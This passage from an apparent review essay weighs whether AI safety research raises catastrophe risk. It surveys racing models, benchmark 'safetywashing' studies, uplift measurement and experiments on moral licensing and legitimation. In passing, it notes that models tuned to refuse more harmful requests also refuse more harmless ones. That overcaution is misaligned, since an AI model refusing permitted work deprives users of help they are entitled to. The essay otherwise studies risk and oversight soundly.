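### Lower danger or faster safety progress

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh help explain why "better safety" is too vague a description. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms whose research could trigger a disaster that permanently ends both their profits. When the firms can see each other stop, neither scales past the point where the percentage gain in profit from scaling a little further falls to the disaster rate. If safety work lowers that rate at every level of technology, this limit moves to a higher level. As with a single company, the effect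 on total risk depends on how quickly profits level off.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of it. The paper finds that faster safety progress makes it easier for both firms to keep to a safe pace, because they can still grow quickly at that pace. But making it less dangerous to run ahead of safety knowledge favours racing. An emergency shutdown system might reduce that danger, whereas steady progress in understanding each new model would help safety knowledge advance faster. Racing can remain stable even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

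Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, built a numerical model of a race between three companies. The companies start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They devote 5% of their computing power to safety and take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule forces each of them to devote 25%, the chance falls to 53.6%. If they instead agree on a common, slower pace of capability research, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%.

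The 75% and the 18 months come from another group's worked example, not from a forecast, and Gan treats 75% as the top of a range. Still, the comparison suggests that safety work during a race can help a lot, but much less than slowing down would. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord includes safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model the companies still gain as much from going faster.

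### The four-premise argument

Safety research could also do harm by changing which company leads. The author of *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* makes this argument in words, without equations. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) It has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
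2. Cautious companies develop capabilities more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to kill everyone.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more of the safety standards that outside researchers develop.

On this account, safety research that nobody has to use slows only the companies that choose to use it. Reckless companies pull ahead, attract investment and use their better models to improve the next ones. The author thinks this is worse than a world with weak safety research and weak policy, where cautious companies would stay close enough to compete for the lead. The best outcome combines strong research with rules that bind everyone, so the author wants more money for lobbying and policy work, preferably without cutting research.

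The first premise is plausible if AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, but less plausible if discoveries spread between companies. In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead.

The author thinks the second premise may be the weakest. Gan's figures suggest that moving five percentage points of a company's computing power from capability research to safety would delay it by only about half a month out of 18. Failed safety checks could cause longer delays, since a company may have to retrain a model, and so could refusing profitable contracts. The author also thinks investors may prefer reckless companies. The success of Anthropic's share sale is some evidence against this, at least for a company that presents itself as cautious.

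The third premise is close to true by definition, but it treats recklessness as a fixed trait. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's last move. If companies behave similarly, a cautious one that falls behind may not stay cautious. The two groups would then be less distinct, but the author's conclusion would be more worrying.

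Most of the disagreement should be about the fourth premise, because cheap safety methods could spread to careless companies too. Suppose a cautious company and a reckless one are equally likely to lead, and the leader has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is cautious and a 20% chance if it is reckless. The overall risk is 15%. New research then halves the cautious company's chance of causing a catastrophe to 5%, but slows the company so much that its chance of leading drops from 50% to 20%. The overall risk rises to 17%.

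If the reckless company adopts enough of the research to reduce its own figure from 20% to 17.5%, the overall risk returns to 15%. Any further adoption makes the research beneficial. A small enough slowdown would also make it beneficial. If the reckless company adopts none of the research, the research does harm only if the cautious company loses more than a third of its original chance of leading. These numbers are invented, but they show that the argument depends on a large slowdown and very little adoption by the reckless company.

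The author acknowledges that even the worst companies might adopt some safety research, but expects financial incentives to limit this. That seems right for expensive tests, but less so for methods that also improve the product. Those methods are also the most likely to cause technical enabling, so the reply answers the fourth premise but brings back a different problem. Modeling Cooperation's exception has a similar drawback, because the careless companies that would benefit most from safety methods may be the least interested in adopting them.

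*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models how the price of computing power affects risk. It finds that subsidizing safety-conscious developers does not reliably make AI safer when those developers are only slightly more safety-conscious than their competitors.

### What theory leaves open

The formal models of racing described here include no lawmakers, voters or recruits who might change their minds after reading about a company's safety work, so they cover risk compensation but almost nothing about legitimation. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* comes closest to filling that gap, with an informal argument that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow an AI system's deployment while they can see that an important safety problem remains unsolved. Solving the problems they understand may therefore bring deployment forward while harder ones, which they don't notice,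 remain. This depends on leaders being willing to wait, and competition might lead them to deploy the system anyway.

Theory can show that useful safety work could increase total risk, but not whether safety work at today's companies does so, because the answer depends on assumptions that nobody has measured well. Even giving firms more resources can raise or lower risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that it always speeds up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, but that its effect on the risk of doom reverses at a critical market size.

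The most important missing measurement is probably how much companies are holding back out of fear. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rivals soon supported him. If companies do slow down, they will be holding back more, so later safety work could lead them to speed up by more.

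## Benchmark studies of whether safety scores track general capability

The formal models in the previous section treat the share of hazard that safety work removes as a known number. Nobody knows that number for a real AI model, so companies often report scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models become generally more capable, a company can train a bigger model, do no extra safety work, and still present the higher score as a safety improvement.

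Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often safety benchmarks behave like this, in a paper that shares the title *Safetywashing* with Scholl's post. They use the word for techniques that people mistake for safety research but that improve a model's safety no more than its other qualities. This definition doesn't require an intent to deceive, and it came up again in a later dispute over Anthropic's Fellows programme.

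### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues made two tables of benchmark scores, one for 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions, and one for 27 base models, which have not had that training. Each table had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. Ren and colleagues then rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others.

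Next they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. They called this sum, the first principal component, a model's capabilities score. It captured about 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models. One number can summarise much of the table because models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in medicine.

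Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score, ranked them again by their score on a safety benchmark, and compared the two orders using Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here are five invented models and two invented safety benchmarks.

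| Model | Capability rank | Rank on benchmark X | d² | Rank on benchmark Y | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | | 2 | | 14 |

With five models, n(n² − 1) is 120, so benchmark X has a correlation of 1 − 12/120 = 0.9 and benchmark Y has 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Benchmark X puts the models in almost the same order as the capability test, so it adds little new information. Benchmark Y's 0.3 means little with so few models, because shuffling five ranks at random gives 0.3 or more about a third of the time.

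Ren and colleagues set their standard for a high correlation by looking at how closely the capability benchmarks correlated with one another. The average among chat models was about 0.68, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation to capabilities looks much like another capability benchmark. They called any correlation below 0.4 low.

### The 2024 results

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. These are some of the results for chat models. Ren and colleagues reversed any scale on which a higher score meant a less safe model, so a negative figure means more capable models scored worse on safety.

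| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | ETHICS: recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| Ethics | MACHIAVELLI: harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice: avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.96 (with accuracy on MMLU) |
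| Calibration | Root mean squared calibration error | 0.20 (with accuracy on MMLU) |
| Robustness | ANLI: deliberately tricky reading questions | 0.82 |
| Robustness | GCG: strings of text that trick a model into harmful answers | −0.28 |
| Hazardous knowledge | WMDP: biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | −0.88, −0.81 and −0.86 |

A benchmark's topic was a poor predictor of how its scores related to capability. ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider wrong, and larger models tend to score higher because they know more about most things. MACHIAVELLI tests what a model does in a game, where more capable models behaved somewhat worse. WMDP scores have a strong negative correlation with capability because the benchmark counts dangerous knowledge against a model. Ren and colleagues consider WMDP a poor tool for safetywashing despite this strong correlation, since a company can't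 improve its score just by scaling.

Whether a calibration measure tracks capability can depend on its formula. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of zero. But the Brier score, where lower is better, adds a second term, p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. That term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated.

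The paper's clearest example of a company using the wrong benchmark is Google DeepMind's use of BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ contains ambiguous questions meant to reveal bias and, for comparison, questions whose answers are stated in the text. Scores on the questions with stated answers had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind presented better results on them as a safety improvement.

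They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability, and that designers look for safety properties that scaling doesn't improve by itself. They argue that developers shouldn't claim better safety unless safety has improved more than capability. They also want researchers to spend less time on problems that bigger models will probably solve, and more on those that will remain or get worse.

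### What a correlation can say about each accusation

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful for safety. If a more capable model repeats fewer common misconceptions, its users get better information. The correlation suggests only that scaling would probably have brought the improvement without any safety work. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can make models more truthful, but point out that it also makes them more useful for building weapons, so the overall risk may not fall.

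A correlation between safety scores and general capability doesn't prove deception. Suppose Halden, an invented chatbot company, switches to a bigger model and truthfully reports that its TruthfulQA score has risen from 50% to 60%. Lawmakers would be wrong to credit Halden's safety team, and Halden would be misleading them if it encouraged that impression. If it explained that bigger models usually score higher, it would not be deceiving them. A critic who alleges deceptive safety-washing therefore needs to examine the company's claims as well as the benchmark. Ren and colleagues think companies report such scores partly for public relations, especially under public or regulatory pressure. That is plausible, but their measurements of models don't establish companies' motives.

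The method can also overlook successful safety work, because it compares different models with one another. Halden could train two copies of the same model, one with a new technique for reducing falsehoods and one without. If the first copy scored higher on TruthfulQA but no higher in mathematics, that would be good evidence that the technique works, however closely TruthfulQA tracks capability across the industry. Ren and colleagues know about such controlled comparisons but doubt that researchers will keep using them. They say that research on robustness to corrupted images once used measures that controlled for capability, and that later work drifted away from them.

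A zero correlation between safety scores and general capability, however, doesn't show whether the research legitimates scaling. Halden's virus filter has little to do with its chatbot's skill at mathematics, so scores on a test of the filter could easily have a correlation near zero. Yet in the earlier example, an honest description of that filter won over lawmakers. Safety research may even provide better cover when its scores don't track capability, since critics can't dismiss it as scaling under another name.

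### Newer tests of the same idea

The 2024 figures are now mostly of historical interest. The main analysis left out closed models such as GPT-4o, and eight of its 26 chat models were different sizes of a single model, Qwen 1.5. Models from one family share data and training methods, so these 26 provide less independent evidence than 26 unrelated models would.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used a much wider set of 53 models from 31 families and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together or formatting problems made the rankings unreliable. They then checked whether benchmarks presented as measuring the same thing rank models in the same order. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability, positively or negatively,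 than with each other. The broad findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

A bias test can end up measuring reasoning. In one question from the BBQ bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues say BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model.

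Refusal was different because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. So a company that makes its model more cautious can raise its score on harmful requests while lowering its score on harmless ones, and a combined "safety score" could hide this trade-off. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found something similar across 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, where a single underlying ability explained 47% of the variation in the models' results and three explained 77%.

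The findings of Desai and colleagues also suggest that a shared test format may have raised some of the correlations in the 2024 study. Benchmarks on which a language model grades free-form answers resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same topic did, and several of the safety tests with high correlations in 2024 were multiple choice, like many of the capability tests. When Ren and colleagues had models write their own answers to TruthfulQA and graded only whether they were true, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.33. Part of that drop came from vague answers, which are easy to keep true, and the correlation was 0.73 when the answers also had to be informative. Format can't explain every high correlation, though, because MT-Bench, a test of how helpful a model is in conversation, uses a language model as the grader and still had a correlation of 0.79.

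Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. One of their four benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Models' scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with their MMLU scores when the researchers averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they used accuracy on the safe records alone. On R-Judge's official measure, a program that always answers "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models they scored.

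Scores on R-Judge and another benchmark, AgentHarm, had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18, which is a good reason to distrust small samples. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can get a good safety score because it is incompetent and lose it as it becomes more capable.

Wang and colleagues found that models with similar scores on academic knowledge could still differ in safety depending on which company made them. They don't claim to know the cause, but the finding fits the idea that a developer's choices matter as well as scale. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, also found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between capability and safety. It measured capability with ratings from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.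 A year earlier, Ren and colleagues had used ratings from the same site, under its old name, as an alignment benchmark. So researchers don't agree on which tests measure capability and which measure safety.

### Raising safety and capability together

A high correlation could also arise if every company gave its more capable models proportionately more safety training. The most capable models would then be the safest, and the benchmark would appear to track capability even though safety work had produced the scores. Base models provide a partial check because they lack this extra training. Among them, Ren and colleagues still found correlations of about 0.70 for both ETHICS and TruthfulQA, so safety training probably isn't the main explanation for those two benchmarks.

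The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory aims to advance safety and capability together. It calls this goal the "AI-45° Law", after the diagonal line on a graph of safety against capability. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model the laboratory built to show that the goal is achievable. The laboratory further trained an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with reinforcement learning, using other models to judge its answers for safety, values and knowledge.

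The model's average score on four safety benchmarks rose from 63.4% to 89.2%, and its average on five general benchmarks rose from 61.2% to 68.9%. It also became less likely to refuse harmless requests. The comparison is with the same starting model, so the gain can't come from a larger model size. If the scores are right, this looks like the kind of progress Ren and colleagues ask for, since safety rose more than general capability. However, points on different benchmarks aren't strictly comparable.

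These results call for caution, mainly because the developer ran the tests itself. It also judged the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, with a safety checker from its own training system, and it admits that this checker sometimes missed harmful content. The score on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 86.3% to 74.9%, although *SafeWork-R1* calls this "no significant drop". The training also directly targeted knowledge and general ability, so the higher general scores don't show that safety training makes models more capable.

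The results show that it is possible to improve safety and capability at once, and that a capability gain is a weak objection to a piece of safety research. The gain is still relevant to scaling, because a safer model that is also better at its job is easier to sell, which can lead to technical enabling.

### Measuring what people can do with a model

Another way to avoid confusing safety with capability is to stop scoring the model's answers and measure how much harm it helps people to do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a ratio called harmful capability uplift:

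U = performance of people with the AI / performance of people without it.

They recommend at least three groups of trials: people working without AI but with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the AI working alone, and people using the AI. The trials with the AI alone help show whether people are contributing anything or only passing on its output.

Halden could use this to test its filter. Suppose people working on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task score 10 out of 100 with a search engine and 40 with an unfiltered chatbot, so U is 4. If they score 15 with the filtered version, U falls to 1.5. Lawmakers would learn more from this drop than from the share of requests the filter blocks, because the drop would include the effect of people rephrasing their questions until one gets through.

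More capable models will probably give more uplift unless something prevents it, so scaling alone shouldn't improve a company's result. But the ratio U can mislead when people do very badly without AI. A rise from 1 point to 5 and a rise from 15 to 75 both give a U of 5, though the second is probably much more dangerous. If people score zero without AI and above zero with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability.

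These studies are also slow, and researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so the results are useful only if the stand-in task predicts the dangerous one well. Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing uplift studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had problems such as small samples and missing control groups. To save time, they suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and running human trials mainly when the prediction looks worrying. This would bring back some of the dependence on benchmarks that uplift studies are supposed to avoid. Uplift studies also cover only misuse by people, so they wouldn't detect a model that causes harm on its own.

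### Do safety advances need frontier models?

Even if benchmarks could perfectly separate safety from capability, a company might still argue that it has to build more capable models to learn how to make them safe. Anthropic's founders gave this reason for starting the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly wrote in 2023 that his company's best safety work had come from its most capable models.

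In 2026, one researcher tested this argument on 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 that had appeared in annual reviews of technical AI safety work. A language model judged how much each one's main result depended on the most capable AI of the time, and could score 477 of them.

| Score | What the main result needed | Share of all scored work | Share of highly cited work |
|---|---|---|---|
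| 1 or 2 | No AI model, or one well behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| 3 | More capable models strengthened it, but weaker ones were enough to establish it | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| 4 | A frontier model | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Only 13 pieces of work needed a frontier model, including OpenAI's research on training its o1 model to reason about safety rules before answering. All 43 theoretical papers scored 1 or 2, the low end of the scale. Research on monitoring and controlling AI systems that might resist supervision needed frontier models most often, but still only 8.9% of the time. The rate was 6.1% for papers with at least one author at a frontier developer and 1.1% for other papers.

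The exact shares are uncertain because the researcher labelled only ten papers by hand and gave the same score as the language model on five, though every disagreement was by a single point and none involved a score of 4. The low share of frontier-dependent work is more reliable. When the researcher rewrote the instructions to favour the companies' argument, the language model still gave a score of 4 to only 5% of a sample of 100 papers. A bigger limitation is that the sample can't include unpublished work inside the companies, where research that needs frontier models is most likely to be.

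The results count against the claim that most safety research has to happen at the frontier. They are weaker evidence against the claim that safety research benefits from scaling, because today's second-rank models would not exist without past scaling. A 2024 paper could use Llama 2, for instance, which was well behind the frontier by then but far more capable than anything available in 2019. Work that scored 1 or 2 fell from 88% of the sample before 2023 to 61% in 2023, perhaps because capable chat models had become available to study. After that the share barely changed, even though the best models kept improving quickly. This suggests that researchers could still do plenty of work of most published kinds during a slowdown at the frontier, at least for a few years, while research on the newest models' behaviour would suffer more.

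## Experiments on whether good deeds buy tolerance for harm

Only experiments on people can show whether honest safety research makes them more willing to accept scaling, since benchmarks measure models. Very few researchers have run such experiments on attitudes to AI companies, but psychologists, economists and climate researchers have tested similar ideas in other fields. Some tested whether people behave worse after doing something good, which is closer to risk compensation. Others tested whether onlookers become more forgiving of someone who has done good, which is closer to legitimation.

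### Moral licensing

Moral licensing is the tendency to behave less morally after doing something good. In experiments that Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published in 2001, people were more willing to favour a man for a stereotypically male job if they had just been given the chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements. Later researchers looked for the same pattern in other behaviour such as giving to charity, cheating and stealing.

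A 2015 meta-analysis by Irene Blanken and colleagues combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants. Each study compared people in a licensing condition, such as having done or recalled a good deed, with a control group. On average, the two groups' behaviour differed by 0.31 standard deviations (d = 0.31). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one from the licensing group would behave worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if licensing didn't exist.

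The studies averaged 81 participants, or about 40 in each of two groups. A study of that size would detect an effect of 0.31 less than a third of the time. Published studies also reported larger effects than unpublished ones, as you would expect if researchers and journals had favoured results that were large by chance.

Kuper and Bott tried to correct for publication bias in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (2019). They first examined whether less precise studies report larger effects, and used that pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. The result was d = −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also estimated how much more often significant results get published than non-significant ones, and correcting for that gave d = 0.18. They thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high. Even at 0.18, a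 person who had done a good deed would behave worse than one who hadn't only 55% of the time.

Several large replications have also found either no effect or a much smaller one, according to Kuper and Bott. Many Labs 3, in which many laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments, reproduced Monin and Miller's finding, but Donnelly (2024) notes in *Moral Licensing* that the effect was smaller than in the original.

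The newest meta-analysis suggests that moral licensing is stronger when people are being watched. *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The average effect was 0.65 when participants were observed and 0.13 when they were not. After a correction for publication bias, moderate evidence of licensing remained for observed participants. This fits the idea that people use a good reputation as cover, perhaps because they expect observers to be lenient. It doesn't show that observers are lenient, and the experiments with observers may have differed from the others in other ways.

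A frontier developer is widely observed, but it makes decisions through managers, lawyers and investors, so laboratory results from individuals apply to it only loosely. If moral licensing did affect managers, it could be worse than ordinary risk compensation, because managers who felt they had earned some moral credit might take more risk even if the safety work had achieved nothing.

The cost of the good deed may matter too. Donnelly cites a 2012 study by Gneezy and colleagues in which good deeds that cost people nothing led to licensing, while costly ones led them to keep behaving well. By that logic, a company would be more likely to treat a pledge that cost it little as a licence than a research programme that used a lot of its computing power. But Donnelly says that psychologists don't understand well when people switch from licensing to consistency, so extending the finding to companies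 is a guess.

### Companies with good records

Consumers may favour a company known for good works because they think it makes better products, or because they like some of what they pay going to a good cause. Prosecutors don't benefit in either way, so if they are lenient towards such a company, a halo effect is a more likely explanation.

*Crime, Punishment and the Halo Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hong and Liskovich, 2015) studied penalties under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. More socially responsible companies paid about $2 million less in fines. Under the economic theory the paper used, only the characteristics of the bribes and how far the company cooperated should determine the fine, and neither was correlated with the company's record of social responsibility. An earlier draft put the difference at $2.5 million,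 almost half the median fine.

These comparisons are observational, because nobody randomly assigned companies to do good works. Hong and Liskovich used an unexpected rise in enforcement to check for reverse causation, and they concluded that a halo effect was a more likely explanation than a conflict of interest among prosecutors. Still, a company with a good record may have better lawyers or differ in some other way that the data don't capture.

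If the halo explanation is right, a company's good works swayed prosecutors who usually know far more about a bribery case than the public does, even though good works elsewhere don't make bribes less harmful. Better information might therefore not solve the problem. Officials who supervise frontier developers could make a similar mistake by becoming more lenient about one danger because of a developer's good work on another. But the prosecutors were setting penalties for past harm. An AI regulator deciding whether to allow a release would be judging a future danger and might be less forgiving, especially if people would blame the regulator for a disaster.

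In *License to Ill* (2013), Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong predicted that leaders who had built up moral credit through socially responsible conduct would feel freer to treat employees, customers and other stakeholders badly. Nealon, writing for the University of California, reports that companies with a record of responsible behaviour were more likely to behave irresponsibly later, especially where the chief executive tried to project a moral image.

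This comparison is observational too. Companies that expect trouble may invest in good works beforehand, which would produce the same sequence without any licensing. The study concerns how companies behave, so it can't show that anyone became more tolerant of them. At most, it gives outsiders a reason to keep checking a developer whose leaders talk a lot about responsibility, even though they might be inclined to check less because of its good record.

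Monin later worked on experiments much closer to the AI debate. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does private regulation preempt public regulation*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined.

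These studies were experiments and measured demand for regulation directly, unlike the studies of bribery and later misconduct. They also included officials and activists, whom surveys of the general public leave out. The condition that nearly every company joins suggests that safety research at one developer may do little to weaken demand for rules, while an industry-wide scheme could weaken it more. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is closer to that condition than anything a single company has published.

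The parallel with AI safety research is imperfect. Pollution programmes tackle the same harm that the regulation would address, so people who learn that a whole industry has cut pollution can reasonably want less regulation. The experiments show that acceptance of self-regulation rose, but they don't show how large a rise was justified. They also tested reactions to what companies promised or did together, and a scientific paper on how to detect deception in a chatbot may affect people differently.

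### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. It could reduce warming without removing greenhouse gases from the air, so critics worried that merely researching or discussing it would weaken support for cutting emissions. Climate researchers often call this worry "moral hazard". The worry resembles the fear that research on making powerful AI safer will weaken support for slowing AI down.

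Several experiments have tested the climate version, mostly by comparing people who were told about geoengineering with people who weren't. *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science* (Fairbrother, 2016) found that, in a nationally representative British sample, a brief introduction to geoengineering had no effect on most people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy or on their trust in climate science.

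In an American experiment, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked people how they would vote on a national carbon tax (*Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts*). Those who had received information about geoengineering were significantly more likely to support the tax, the opposite of what the critics feared. Perhaps news that scientists are considering such a drastic measure makes climate change seem more serious.

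In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) ran a more demanding, preregistered test with a representative sample of 2,284 Americans. They measured what people did, including donating to climate charities and clicking on links to climate petitions, as well as what they said, including whether they supported a carbon tax and intended to reduce their own emissions. Control groups helped separate the effect of learning about geoengineering from that of being reminded about climate change.

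They found no significant moral hazard. That alone would be weak evidence, since a study can miss a real effect, so they also ran an equivalence test. This checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a size chosen as negligible, and the result suggested there was no meaningful effect.

The largest experiment, reported in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* (Merk and Wagner, 2024), reached about 340,000 people on Facebook. It tested whether messages about geoengineering changed people's willingness to support a large American environmental charity, compared with ordinary climate messages. The geoengineering messages mostly neither raised nor lowered support, and the exceptions involved extreme messengers or extreme framings.

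These four experiments used different samples and outcomes, and together they form a better replication record than moral licensing has. They are evidence against the simple idea that people stop caring about a hazard as soon as they hear about a possible technical fix. A defender of AI safety research could fairly cite them, particularly the American result on the carbon tax, because alarming safety research may also make readers more supportive of regulation.

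The experiments don't test the situation that most concerns critics of AI companies, where a frontier developer does the safety research, causes the hazard and profits from being allowed to continue. The climate experiments mostly tested the effect of information about a technology, not of an oil company citing its own geoengineering research as a reason to let it drill. Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024) quotes Gernot Wagner, who worked on the Facebook experiment, making a similar point. He called the role of vested interests "the big question" and said that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want".

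These experiments also test only whether people change their minds soon after reading a few paragraphs or a Facebook message, so they can't show whether years of safety research make an industry seem normal.

### The nearest AI experiment

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied whether a developer's safety work was real or merely claimed and measured support for regulation or continued development. Research on "AI washing" mostly concerns companies that lie about how much AI they use rather than about safety. *AI-washing* (2025) reports an online experiment on how consumers judge companies that overstate or understate their use of AI. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) still lists the effect of such claims on consumer trust as a question for future research.

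The closest experiment is in the appendix to *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), a May 2024 survey of American adults and AI researchers about whether AI systems could have conscious experiences. Participants imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Some got no further information, some read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences for the AI less likely, and others read that it had no such safeguards. Everyone then rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

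| What people read | Public: average support | Public: share in favour | AI researchers: average support | AI researchers: share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 0.04 | 42% | 0.52 | 54% |
| No safeguards | −0.70 | 21% | −0.60 | 22% |
| Safeguards in place | 0.25 | 48% | 0.54 | 56% |

Whether these results look like legitimation depends on the comparison. Support was about one point higher on a five-point scale for a company with safeguards than for one without them, a large gap. But telling people about safeguards didn't significantly raise support compared with telling them nothing. One explanation is that people already assume a serious company will have safeguards, so support changes mainly when they learn that it doesn't.

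If the public has come to expect safety research from frontier developers, one more good paper might gain a company almost no support, while closing its whole safety team would lose it a great deal. Critics who say that the work helps sustain scaling and defenders who say that publishing it changes nobody's mind could then both be right.

The experiment can't settle this. Among the public, average support was 0.21 points higher with safeguards than with no information, but with about 240 people per group, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to nearly half a point. The safeguards protected the AI from suffering, whereas most safety research is meant to protect people. Participants judged a project at an imaginary employer and had no chance to support or oppose a law. They also had no reason to doubt that the safeguards existed, so the experiment couldn't distinguish the effect of honest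 claims from that of exaggerated ones.

### An experiment with four groups

An experiment to separate deception from legitimation would need four groups of people, chosen at random. The example is again Halden, the invented company with the virus filter. Everyone would first read about the danger and the lawmakers' inspection bill, and the groups would differ only in what they then learned about the filter. The made-up scores below show each group's average willingness, from 0 to 100, to let Halden train a larger model.

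| Group | What people read about Halden's filter | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing; they read an unrelated text of the same length | 40 |
| True account | It blocks two requests in three | 46 |
| Exaggerated account | It stops these requests | 55 |
| Exaggeration, then correction | It stops these requests, followed by evidence that one in three gets through | 43 |

With these scores, the true account raised acceptance by 6 points, which is legitimation. Exaggeration added another 9 points, which Halden gained through deception. The correction then removed 12 points, leaving Halden 3 points worse off than if it had been honest from the start, presumably because people disliked being misled.

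If instead the true account scored 40 and the exaggerated one 55, the added acceptance would come entirely from deception. If both scored 55, Halden would have gained nothing by exaggerating, and exposing the false claims would not reduce its support. A score of 50 after the correction would mean that part of the false impression had survived, as people sometimes keep relying on a claim after learning that it is wrong.

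The last two groups roughly put the disclosure test into practice, since the correction supplies the missing fact. But people in these groups also learn that Halden exaggerated, and may punish it for that. Comparing them with the group that read the true account helps separate the effect of the fact from the effect of Halden being caught.

Research on greenwashing offers a model for this part of the design. Kolcava's *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (2022) used a survey experiment with a representative sample of 2,112 Swiss voters to study how accusations of greenwashing affect support for regulation. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* draws on the greenwashing literature to suggest that inflated claims may bring a company temporary legitimacy and then erode trust once they are exposed. The group that reads the correction would test whether this also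 holds for safety claims.

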